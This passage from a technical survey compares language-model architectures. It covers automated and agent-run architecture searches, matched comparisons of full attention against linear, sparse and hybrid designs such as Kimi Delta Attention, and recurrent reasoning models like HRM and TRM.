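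*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moved further from the standard transformer. The Nvidia team started with Alibaba's pretrained transformer Qwen2.5-1.5B and froze its feed-forward weights. They gave each attention layer a linear-attention alternative and trained the two together, choosing between them at random at each training step. This let them test many arrangements without training a new model for each. Only two layers were critical for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and two or three for finding facts in a long text.

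Their 2-billion-weight model keeps full attention in two layers. For most of the others, they compared existing types of linear attention and chose Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a gate that fades old memory. They then added a convolution whose weights depend on the input. The resulting hybrid scored 60.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.3 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-1.7B, and generated text 47 times as fast with 64,000 tokens of context.

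Gu and colleagues argue that a design that fails this kind of test is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. That is reasonable for designs similar to the transformer. But the frozen feed-forward weights were trained with softmax attention, so a design that needs very different weights would fail the test even if it were better when trained from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that designs found this way may not be the best when trained from scratch.

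Later work has made this kind of search more thorough and reduced the compute it needs. *Jet-Nemotron* follows only the most promising placements of full attention, while *Super Apriel* (2026) fits a formula to the results and uses it to compare every placement within a given compute budget. *DASH* (2026) reduces the search to minutes on one graphics processor, and its hybrids beat the Jet-Nemotron models at retrieval from long texts. In a test on images, *JetViT* (2026) reports scores of 68.74 for full attention, 61.48 for linear attention alone, and 66.43 for the best mixture of linear attention and attention within small windows. All of these searches choose each layer from a short list of options, so they can find a better hybrid but not a new kind of network.

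### Searches run by AI agents

Language models can now propose designs, write the code and run the tests, so a search is no longer limited to options that people specified in advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, one of the best-known systems of this kind, repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It has mostly made existing transformers run faster. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a speedup of up to 32.5 percent for FlashAttention, a standard program for computing attention, and Google Cloud reports that a 23 percent speedup of one operation cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Both changes leave what the network computes, and therefore its architecture, the same.

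AlphaEvolve has also searched for new designs on a small scale. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers used it to improve probes, small networks that read the internal vectors of a large model. Starting from a simple attention probe, AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap to the best possible performance, though the gains were smaller on new data than during the search. The researchers had told it to suggest crazy ideas, and late in the run its best programs contained hard-to-understand comments about things like "Holographic Attention".

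Many agent searches are hill climbing in practice. The agent in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) makes one change, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the loss improves and otherwise undoes it, and repeats this about 100 times. Noise creates the most false minima when each design gets a single short run, as it does here. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that a similar script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy still found about 20 improvements to a training program he had already tuned carefully, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent. If each edit helps on its own, the tuned program was not at a local minimum, although some of the edits may have changed the training procedure rather than the network.

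The largest published agent search is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention model built on the delta rule, and ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights. The search found 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet, so DeltaNet was far from a local minimum at that scale. The researchers retrained about 150 of these designs with 340 million weights and reported that 105 beat every existing design in their comparison.

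They then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights. The best one beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average across 14 tests, while Mamba-2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.29 on six new tests. Some of the advantage is therefore probably noise again, from choosing the luckiest of many candidates.

Most of the 105 winners combine several memory paths with gates and convolutions, and few use anything unusual, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each idea, and it rated 10.1 percent of the ideas in all designs as original, but only 6.6 percent of those in the winners. The rest came from a library of about 100 papers or from earlier experiments. The researchers consider this reliance on existing ideas sensible in a specialized field,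 but a search that never left its basin would produce the same pattern.

Other researchers see the same tendency as a weakness. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that language models often propose designs biased towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a model's proposals improved quickly and then levelled off. A conventional search that started from there and recombined the design's parts found further improvements.

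In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) aimed to escape such local minima by giving each agent in a team of 16, all copies of GPT-6 Astra, the background of a different discipline, such as dynamical systems or adaptive filtering. The agents had 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a successor of the linear attention used in *Jet-Nemotron*. The researchers scored each design on language modelling, common sense and retrieval, with the baseline at 0.

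The full team reached a score of 1.04 on its 68th attempt. Without the backgrounds, the search reached 0.54 on attempt 22 and never improved on it. Agents with no memory of their own earlier work reached 0.56, and a team whose members simply took turns reached 0.76. Each setup was run only once, so luck could explain part of the differences.

The path to the winning design resembles the example with three choices. One agent added a memory vector alongside the table in Gated DeltaNet-2, and two others refined it. The next revision updated the table before the vector, which improved language modelling but hurt common sense and retrieval. Another agent worked out from this result that the vector should be updated first, which produced the best design. A program that undid every harmful change would not have kept that result to learn from.

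With 1.3 billion weights, the new design beat its predecessor in every category. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text was 15.74, compared with 16.05. Its loss was therefore about 0.7 percent lower, a reduction that would take roughly 15 percent more compute under the simple scaling law.

### Nothing far from a transformer

None of these searches has produced a successful design far from a transformer. The results are transformers, hybrids or new forms of linear attention, and almost all keep the transformer's alternating feed-forward layers. The same is true of searches with broader aims. Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, asked 11 agents to look beyond standard transformers, and one of the two resulting model families consists of transformers.

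Human designers have stayed in the same region of the design space. Tan and colleagues catalogued 59 releases up to September 2026. The designs became more varied, but the strongest open models still retrieve information from individual stored tokens.

This would be good evidence against a distant, better design if the searches could have found one, but most could not. Liu and colleagues allowed changes only to the memory part of the network and rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. ASI-Arch stopped any run more than twice as slow as its baseline, which rules out designs that run slowly on current chips. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also limits its architecture task to linear attention, and its agents start with notes from 100 papers on it and related subjects.

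ASI-Arch discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10 percent below the baseline, on the assumption that the model must be seeing the tokens it was supposed to predict. That assumption is nearly always right, but the rule would also discard a real improvement of that size, which by the simple scaling law would lower the loss as much as using about eight times the compute.

One way to remove the bias towards known designs is to build complete networks with no initial architecture and no list of permitted parts, as *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) does. Such a search would still depend on its language model's knowledge of published designs. To provide much evidence about rivals of the transformer, it would also have to train each unfamiliar design more than once, at several sizes and with settings that suit it.

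Existing searches show that the transformer isn't strictly at a local minimum, because small edits keep improving it. Primer did so with two, and *Jet-Nemotron* produced a much faster model of similar accuracy by replacing most of the attention layers. A more plausible worry is that small improvements lead towards a good design while a much better one lies in another basin. Most searches so far have covered too narrow a range of architectures to test this.

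## Architecture comparisons: full attention against its rivals

Automated searches train thousands of small models, but developers choosing a design for a real product train a few large ones, usually one with full attention and a rival that replaces some or all of it. These comparisons cover only a handful of points in the architecture landscape, but they measure performance at those points much better.

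### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison is informative only if the two designs have the same number of weights, the same training text, the same compute and equally careful tuning. The first three are fairly easy to match. Tuning is harder, because each design has its own best learning rate and finding it takes many training runs. Suppose a transformer reaches a loss of 3.00 at its best learning rate, 0.0003, while a rival reaches 3.05 at that rate but 2.95 at 0.0001. A researcher who trains both at 0.0003 will reject the better design. The opposite mistake, favoring the rival because the transformer was poorly tuned, is probably more common in papers that introduce a new design, since researchers have more reason to tune their own design well.

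Small training runs can mislead even when the tuning is equal. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that at the scale university researchers can usually afford, about 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. A new design's gain of 2 points may therefore be luck. Loss can mislead too. Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba models memorize quickly, so they often have a lower loss than transformers early in training, yet they do badly at complex reasoning.

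Some skills don't appear at this scale. One of Allen-Zhu's tests gives the birth years of three people, matches each of three others to one of them born in the same year, and asks for the others' birth years. Every model in the study did no better than guessing. When both designs score at chance, their scores don't show which would learn the skill sooner with more training.

### Testing one skill at a time

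Allen-Zhu's remedy is to train small models on artificial data that exercises a single skill, with as many examples as the model needs. There are five tasks:

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links and name the item at the end |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Recall facts from invented biographies, each seen 100 times |
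| Mano | Using stored knowledge | Evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 |
| Lano | Language structure | Write sentences that obey an ambiguous artificial grammar |

In Depo, the prompt might contain the links A→C, C→D, D→B and B→A, and the question might be which letter comes three links after A. The answer is B. The model has to answer without a chain of thought, because writing out the steps would turn the task into a series of simple look-ups. Allen-Zhu tests this because internal and written reasoning steps multiply. A model that takes four internal steps for each of eight written steps covers 32 in total.

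In the first round, the transformer did best on Depo and Lano. Mamba-2 did well on the two knowledge tasks, and Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer on Brevo. GLA, a gated form of linear attention, was weakest overall. But this ranking partly reflected a small component that only some designs had.

Attention is an inefficient way to pass information between neighbouring tokens. Suppose a text contains "Anna 7" and later asks for the number after "Anna". The query at the second "Anna" can find the first, but the first holds no information about the 7 because the mask hides later tokens. Transformers usually solve this with two layers, as in the experiments of Varre and colleagues. One layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the other can match the query to the 7. On texts of 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of 128 numbers to do this, while a two-layer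 one needed 16.

Allen-Zhu's Canon layer does the local copying directly. It adds to each vector a learned mixture of that vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Each w is a list of weights, one for each entry of the vector. With this addition, one attention layer and vectors of 16 numbers are enough to solve the "Anna" problem. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, Canon layers increase the number of weights by 0.0063 percent. A simple implementation slows the model by 12 to 21 percent, depending on whether it is training or generating text.

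On Depo, an ordinary transformer trained on chains of up to eight links scored close to zero on chains of four. With Canon layers, it got more than half of the eight-link questions right. Canon layers also took GLA from one link to four, ahead of Mamba-2. Mamba-2 already contains a small convolution of this kind, and when Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba-2 fell to the level of GLA without Canon layers. Most of the difference among these linear designs therefore came from a convolution that takes little compute and can be added to any of them. Google's Primer search had found a similar convolution four years earlier.

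Once every design had Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40 percent more knowledge than the transformers, but the transformers followed chains two to four times as long. The linear models' chains were shorter because small errors in writing to each layer's table and reading from it accumulated from one step to the next. Allen-Zhu rules out a shortage of memory, since each table was far larger than the task required.

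All the models had the same limited amount of training, so the results measure how quickly a design learns a skill, not whether it can learn it. Allen-Zhu left out hybrids to isolate the contribution of each part. Early results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on ordinary text, are consistent with these results.

### Earlier comparisons and what has changed

Published improvements to the transformer have a poor record in careful comparisons. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues asked why practitioners had adopted so few of them. They tested more than 40 in a single codebase, on a model with about 220 million weights, and most brought no improvement. They suggested that the gains might have depended on details of the original code or on the few tasks in the original experiments.

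Yi Tay and colleagues later compared ten families of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. They found that a design's pretraining loss did not reliably predict its score on practical tasks, and that the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

Image models are a rare case in which two very different designs have been compared at similar compute. In 2020, the first vision transformers beat convolutional networks after training on hundreds of millions of images but lost to them on smaller collections. This fits the experiments of d'Ascoli and colleagues, in which convolutional constraints guided training towards solutions that worked on new images. In 2023, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, reported that a convolutional design trained on a much larger collection was about as accurate as the best vision transformers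 when given similar compute, so part of the transformers' lead had come from more training compute.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 study with newer modifications. They trained a standard transformer with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens, with the same settings and almost exactly the same number of operations. They trained the standard model three times to measure random variation. The standard deviation of its average score over 12 tests was 0.2 points, much less than the swings Allen-Zhu describes, presumably because averaging over many tests cancels some of the noise.

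Six of the 19 modifications beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations. With that many candidates, one could appear to win by luck, so Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, which only two passed. One was Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points. The other gained 0.7 points, but its training broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds.

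The declines were far larger than the gains. One modification replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Its loss was only 2.4 percent higher, but its average score fell by 16 points. A search based only on loss would have ranked it close to the original.

Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw on earlier layers through an attention score, lost 6 points in this study, yet Moonshot uses them in Kimi K3 and the Russian company Yandex measured clear gains from them. Hyper-connections, which widen the residual path, lost 2 points and failed to train at 3 billion weights, but Raschka notes that DeepSeek V4 uses a constrained version of them. Zhao and colleagues gave every modification the standard model's settings, and they concede that a tuned recipe might have rescued the runs that broke down. Researchers have spent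 years tuning those settings for ordinary transformers, so the transformer may look like a local minimum partly because the modifications were trained with settings that suit it better.

The rivals have improved as well. According to *Kimi Linear*, linear attention trailed softmax attention even on short texts until researchers added gates and the delta rule. Developers now also combine full attention with its rivals in the same model.

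### How Kimi Delta Attention updates its memory

For each token, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) updates its table S by the rule

S ← (I − βkkᵀ)DS + βkvᵀ

Here D holds the fading factors, one for each row (Diag(α) in the earlier notation), and β sets the strength of the correction. Multiplying out the brackets gives a form that is easier to read:

S ← DS + βk(vᵀ − kᵀDS)

The layer first fades the table. It then reads the value kᵀDS that the faded table holds under the key, and writes only the difference between this and the new value.

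Suppose a text says that Anna lives in Paris and later that she has moved to Rome. Let the key for Anna's home be (0.6, 0.8), let Paris be (10, 0) and Rome (0, 10), and let β be 1. In this example, D leaves the first row alone and halves the second:

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | Reading with Anna's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris written | (6, 0) | (8, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Table faded | (6, 0) | (4, 0) | (6.8, 0) |
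| Rome written | (1.92, 6) | (−1.44, 8) | (0, 10) |

The correction removes what is left of Paris, so the table returns Rome exactly. Plain linear attention would return (10, 10), a blend of both cities. With β at 0.5, KDA would return (3.4, 5), a compromise that might suit a text where the move is only a rumour.

The fading gradually removes information that no longer matters but that nothing later contradicts. Gated DeltaNet applies one factor to the whole table, while KDA has one for each row, so a single KDA head can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. A row with a constant factor of 0.999 still holds 90 percent of an entry after 100 tokens, while a row with a factor of 0.9 holds almost none of it. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if every row has the same factor, and that β is still a single number in KDA,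 so the correction is equally strong for every row.

However good the rule, a table of fixed size can't return every earlier token exactly. Moonshot therefore puts one full-attention layer after every three KDA layers. The team compared several ratios at equal compute and measured perplexity on text unlike the training data:

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 5.77 |
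| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The best ratio of KDA to full-attention layers gives a loss about 1.2 percent lower than full attention alone, equivalent to roughly a quarter more compute under the simple scaling law. Perplexity changes by less than 1 percent between one and seven KDA layers per full-attention layer, so the exact ratio hardly matters within that range.

### Kimi Linear's matched test

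Moonshot's main experiment pretrained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion were active per token. One used full attention in every layer, in a version that compresses its keys and values. The others were hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and one with KDA. The KDA model is called Kimi Linear. These are some of the scores, including tests on which full attention won:

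| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), pretrained | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, after instruction training | 65.7 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), after instruction training | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus (programming), after instruction training | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Frames (long texts) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
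| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

After pretraining, Kimi Linear scored at least as high as full attention on all 14 tests, with an average lead of 1.6 points. Its 3.8-point lead on MMLU-Pro, one of the largest, fell to 1.7 after instruction training. Full attention won 2 of the 12 tests at that stage, so the abstract's claim that Kimi Linear won on every task is slightly too strong. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the two models started at about the same accuracy, but Kimi Linear improved faster.

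Moonshot designed KDA, and each score comes from a single training run. However, in a separate series of five model sizes, the team tuned the settings for full attention and reused them unchanged for the hybrid. If that biased the comparison, it probably favoured full attention.

Kimi Linear's savings over full attention depend on context length. Three quarters of its layers have no cache that grows with the text, so its KV cache is up to 75 percent smaller. It processes prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as full attention does, but it is 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. *Kimi Linear* reports that at a million tokens the model also generates text up to 6 times as fast, partly because smaller caches let a server process more requests together.

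### Kimi K3 and the problem of credit

In July 2026, Moonshot scaled the design up almost sixtyfold. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active per token. At launch, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own evaluation.

In the launch announcement for K3 (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot reports that the model turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. By the simple scaling law, that is equivalent to a loss about 4.5 percent lower. Moonshot attributes the gain to a combination of KDA, Attention Residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data, without separating their contributions. K3 shows that a hybrid can train stably at an enormous size and come close to the frontier, but nobody has published a comparison with a full-attention version of K3,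 so it doesn't establish that KDA beats full attention at that size.

Yandex has published the closest thing to a breakdown. Its model, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes, has 36 KDA layers, 12 full-attention layers and Attention Residuals. The team trained four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time:

| Version | Average score | Gain |
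|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.03 | |
| New training data | 66.95 | 3.92 |
| New architecture | 68.61 | 1.66 |
| New training settings | 69.12 | 0.51 |

The gain from the data was more than twice the gain from the architecture, which raised programming scores by 2.8 points but lowered mathematics scores by 0.7. These figures depend on the order of the changes. The baseline was already a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and full attention, so the table contains no model that uses only full attention. In separate tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised MMLU-Pro scores by 5 points. Yandex also found that loss on held-out text predicted benchmark rankings poorly, as Allen-Zhu and Zhao and colleagues had.

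### MiniMax's two reversals

The Chinese company MiniMax mixed linear attention with full attention in its MiniMax-Text-01 model, but returned to full attention for M2. The hybrid had seemed to match full attention on the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and long texts. Haohai Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that at larger scale it had clear deficits in reasoning that links several facts. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention there too. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or which other weaknesses remained.

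For its next model, M2, which has 230 billion weights, MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer. Before settling on this, the team tried sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, in some of the layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports these scores, among others:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
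| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating from a grammar book in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service in a shop (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, stresses that the short-text results were mixed and that large gaps appeared only with long texts. The test also put the hybrid at a disadvantage, because MiniMax converted it from a full-attention model and continued its pretraining instead of training it from scratch. Sun writes that the attention heads that look up earlier text form early and that continued training can hardly change them. Sliding windows can evidently work in a model designed around them. Xiaomi's largest model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), with about a trillion weights, uses a window of only 128 tokens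 in 60 of its 70 layers and global attention in the other 10.

MiniMax had practical reasons too. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding when developers stored its numbers in a compact format, and it didn't work well with two standard ways of saving time. In prefix caching, a server keeps the results for a text that many requests share, such as the files of a software project. Full attention's KV cache has a separate entry for every token, so the server can reuse the entries for any opening stretch of the text. Linear attention's recurrent memory blends all the tokens together, so the server can't remove the last 50. It has to save copies at intervals and recompute from the nearest earlier one. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so the server also has to go back whenever a guess is wrong.

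Sun thought these problems were solvable, and engineers have since solved much of them. Moonshot implemented prefix caching for KDA and charges $0.30 per million input tokens for K3 when the text is cached and $3 otherwise. According to Kimi, more than 90 percent of input tokens in programming work come from the cache. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on Nvidia's hybrids of Mamba and attention layers, describes how to combine both techniques by saving one extra copy of the Mamba memory just before the large model resumes.

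MiniMax gave up full attention again with M3 in 2026, this time for sparse rather than linear attention. According to MiniMax's model card, M3 reads a prompt 9 times as fast as M2 and generates text 15 times as fast with a million tokens of context. Each query attends to a fixed budget of 2,048 stored tokens, and Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, cites a 28.4-fold reduction in attention computation per token at that length. MiniMax states that quality does not suffer, but comparing M3's scores with M2's would not show whether sparse attention lowers quality, because M3 also has more weights and new training data.

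Sparse attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, which avoids most of the caching difficulties and allows exact recall when it selects the right tokens. Moonshot also adopted it in K3.1 Pro, whose sparse layers have the same budget. The two companies made opposite choices in 2025, but both now use sparse attention to look up distant text.

### State-space models without attention

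Models without attention have improved too. Mamba-3, which Lahoti and colleagues designed for efficient text generation, makes three changes to Mamba-2. One is a memory update that uses the previous token as well as the current one. This resembles a two-token Canon layer and makes the usual short convolution unnecessary.

Mamba-3's memory consists of complex numbers. Mamba-2's decay factor can shrink a memory entry but never reverse its sign, whereas multiplying by a complex number can also rotate the entry. To compute whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the layer can turn an entry by half a circle at each 1. After 1, 0, 1, 1, the entry has made three half-turns and points backwards, so the number of ones is odd. On arithmetic tasks of this type, Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3 was almost always right.

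The last change lets each token write several entries at once. This takes up to four times as many operations but hardly any more time, because the chip had spent much of its time waiting for data from memory.

With 1.5 billion weights, Mamba-3 beat a transformer by 2.2 points on average, Mamba-2 by 1.9 and Gated DeltaNet by 1.8. It also matched Mamba-2's perplexity with half the memory size. Allen-Zhu warns about gaps of this size between models this small. Allen-Zhu's linear models trailed transformers on tests that require looking things up in the prompt, even with Canon layers.

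The two results are compatible if each family is better at different tasks, as Arda and colleagues argue from theory. They study in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt. They prove that attention needs far less width to find an earlier input by its content, which explains the trouble with look-ups. But they also find that state-space models do better when every example in the prompt is a noisy instance of one hidden rule and the model has to refine its estimate of the rule as the examples arrive. In the simplest versions of the two designs, linear attention gives every example in its window the same weight, while a state-space layer gives older examples steadily less.

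For both the state-space layer and linear attention, the total excess error after T examples grows in proportion to √T. The state-space layer has the smallest constant possible for any layer whose weights depend only on an example's age, and linear attention doesn't. A model therefore gains by using recurrent layers to keep a running summary and a few attention layers to find specific passages, as Kimi Linear does. Arda and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with ordinary transformers and Mamba-2.

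### Quality, cost and the shape of the ground

Replacing most full-attention layers with good linear ones causes no measurable loss of quality on short texts and may improve it slightly. The gain in Moonshot's ratio experiment is equivalent to using about a quarter more compute, and Yandex gained more from better data than from a better architecture. Removing all full attention is riskier, and quality drops on long texts and on reasoning that links several facts, which ordinary benchmarks rarely test. MiniMax's first hybrid passed the standard tests and still disappointed, so equal scores on those tests are weak evidence of equal quality.

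The designs differ much more clearly in speed, but only on long contexts. Below about 16,000 tokens, Kimi Linear was hardly faster than full attention, while at a million tokens the newer designs generate text several times as fast. Sun says that with unlimited compute there would be little reason to use efficient attention. Developers now have a strong reason to use it, because an agent that works for hours on a large software project fills a long context.

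Some changes to the transformer therefore affect performance much more than others. Changing the ratio of KDA to full attention from 1 to 7 hardly affects the loss, whereas replacing the softmax with a sigmoid worsens results by 16 points, at least under standard settings. The changes that do little harm keep some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens. Developers have used such changes to move from full attention to hybrids without passing through worse models, so these comparisons don't suggest that the transformer is a local minimum surrounded by high barriers.

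But these language models, like the results of the automated searches, share most of the transformer's structure, so they provide no evidence about designs very different from it. Of the comparisons here, only the one between convolutional networks and vision transformers involves two designs that people developed separately over many years, and neither design performed better.

The measured gaps are all far smaller than the factor of a million that would make full attention insufficient in practice, though full attention could still lack some skill that the tests don't cover.

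## Designs offered as replacements

Several research groups have built networks they present as successors to the transformer, or at least as a different kind of architecture. The best known carry out many steps of computation in their hidden state (the vectors inside the network) before they produce any output.

### Computing without writing

A model that writes a chain of thought chooses one token at the end of each pass, and the next pass starts from that token. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 15 bits, although the model computes it from a vector of hundreds of numbers. The KV cache preserves some of the information that the token leaves out, but the model still has to generate every step as text, which takes time and fills the context.

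A network that reasons in hidden state feeds its vectors back into its layers several times and turns only the final ones into an answer. Its memory doesn't grow with the number of steps, and one vector can hold several possibilities. Suppose a puzzle asks whether a chain of links leads from A to Z, and A links to B, C and D. A written chain usually follows the branches one after another, but a looping network can hold all three and extend them together. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical construction that does this. It also cites a result that favors written reasoning, that sampling written tokens is naturally suited to approximate counting.

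Looping overcomes the one-pass limit only if the number of rounds grows with the problem. A network that always loops 16 times is equivalent to one 16 times as deep, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies to every fixed depth.

Hidden-state reasoning does not require a new architecture either. Engdahl and colleagues credit an earlier method, Coconut, with demonstrating such reasoning in a language model. Coconut is a transformer that receives its own last hidden vector as its next input, instead of a token.

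### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). With only 27 million weights, it solved 41 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

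HRM contains two small four-layer transformers. One updates a set of working vectors twice, then the other updates the draft answer once. This cycle runs twice per round for up to 16 rounds, or up to 384 layers of computation in total. Training compares the draft with the correct answer after every round, so the model learns to improve whatever draft it receives.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights. TRM stores the question, a draft answer and working notes as vectors. Each round has three cycles, and in each cycle the network revises the notes six times and then the answer once. After each round, software can decode the draft into a readable grid, but the notes don't decode into anything meaningful.

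TRM learned from 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and solved 87.4 percent of 423,000 very hard new ones. HRM solved 55 percent, and the language models in the comparison, such as DeepSeek R1, solved none. This version of TRM replaced attention with an ordinary layer that has a separate weight for every pair of cells, which is practical on a grid of 81 cells. With attention, the score fell to 74.7 percent. On mazes of 30 by 30 cells, the version with attention solved 85.3 percent and the one without it solved none.

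*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that TRM won first place among the papers in that year's contest. The best language models now solve nearly all of the ARC puzzles:

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | Public |
| HRM | 27 million | 32% | 2% | Hidden |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | Not reported | Public |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 94.5% | 60.4% | Hidden |
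| GPT-6.2 | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% | Hidden |

The scores of the two language models come from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't disclose what types of layers GPT-6.2 uses, but Kimi K3's published design is a hybrid transformer. Kimi K3 has 400,000 times as many weights as TRM, so TRM's score remains remarkable for its size.

### Where the puzzle scores come from

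HRM's designers attributed its success to its two speeds of processing, which they compared to the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this by replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM with less compute. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that HRM's gains may come largely from looping, not from the hierarchy.

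The rounds of refinement mattered much more. Training with two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and training with eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

The ARC Prize researchers also found that HRM answers a puzzle from only the new grid and an identification number, without the puzzle's examples. It learns the rule for each number during training, so the training data has to include the worked examples of every test puzzle, though not the test answers. When the researchers removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. HRM needs further training before it can attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data.

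TRM inherited this method. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM a blank or wrong identification number, and its score fell from 40 percent to zero. They traced 10.75 of the 40 points to a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with changes such as rotated grids or swapped colours. The recursion added little at answering time, raising accuracy from 38.25 percent after the first step to 40.5 percent at the end.

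These results apply to one trained version of TRM on ARC puzzles. Depth clearly helps on Sudoku, where TRM's accuracy in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests rose from 63.2 percent with 7 layers of computation per round to 87.4 percent with 42, then levelled off. That fits the puzzle, in which filling one cell constrains the next.

### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway calls its Dragon Hatchling (BDH) a post-transformer architecture. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, start from an old theory of learning in the brain, according to which a connection strengthens when one neuron fires and another fires right after it. BDH has a large number of artificial neurons, n, and a memory table S with an entry for each pair:

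S ← (S + yxᵀ)U

Here x and y list how strongly each neuron fires at two successive stages, and U fades or rotates older entries. If one neuron fires at 0.5 and another then fires at 0.8, the entry for that pair grows by 0.4.

BDH keeps the running table of linear attention, with neurons in place of keys and values. Kosowski and colleagues describe the version they trained as a linear attention block and a feed-forward block, and call the architecture "attention-based". BDH is therefore a transformer by the broad definition.

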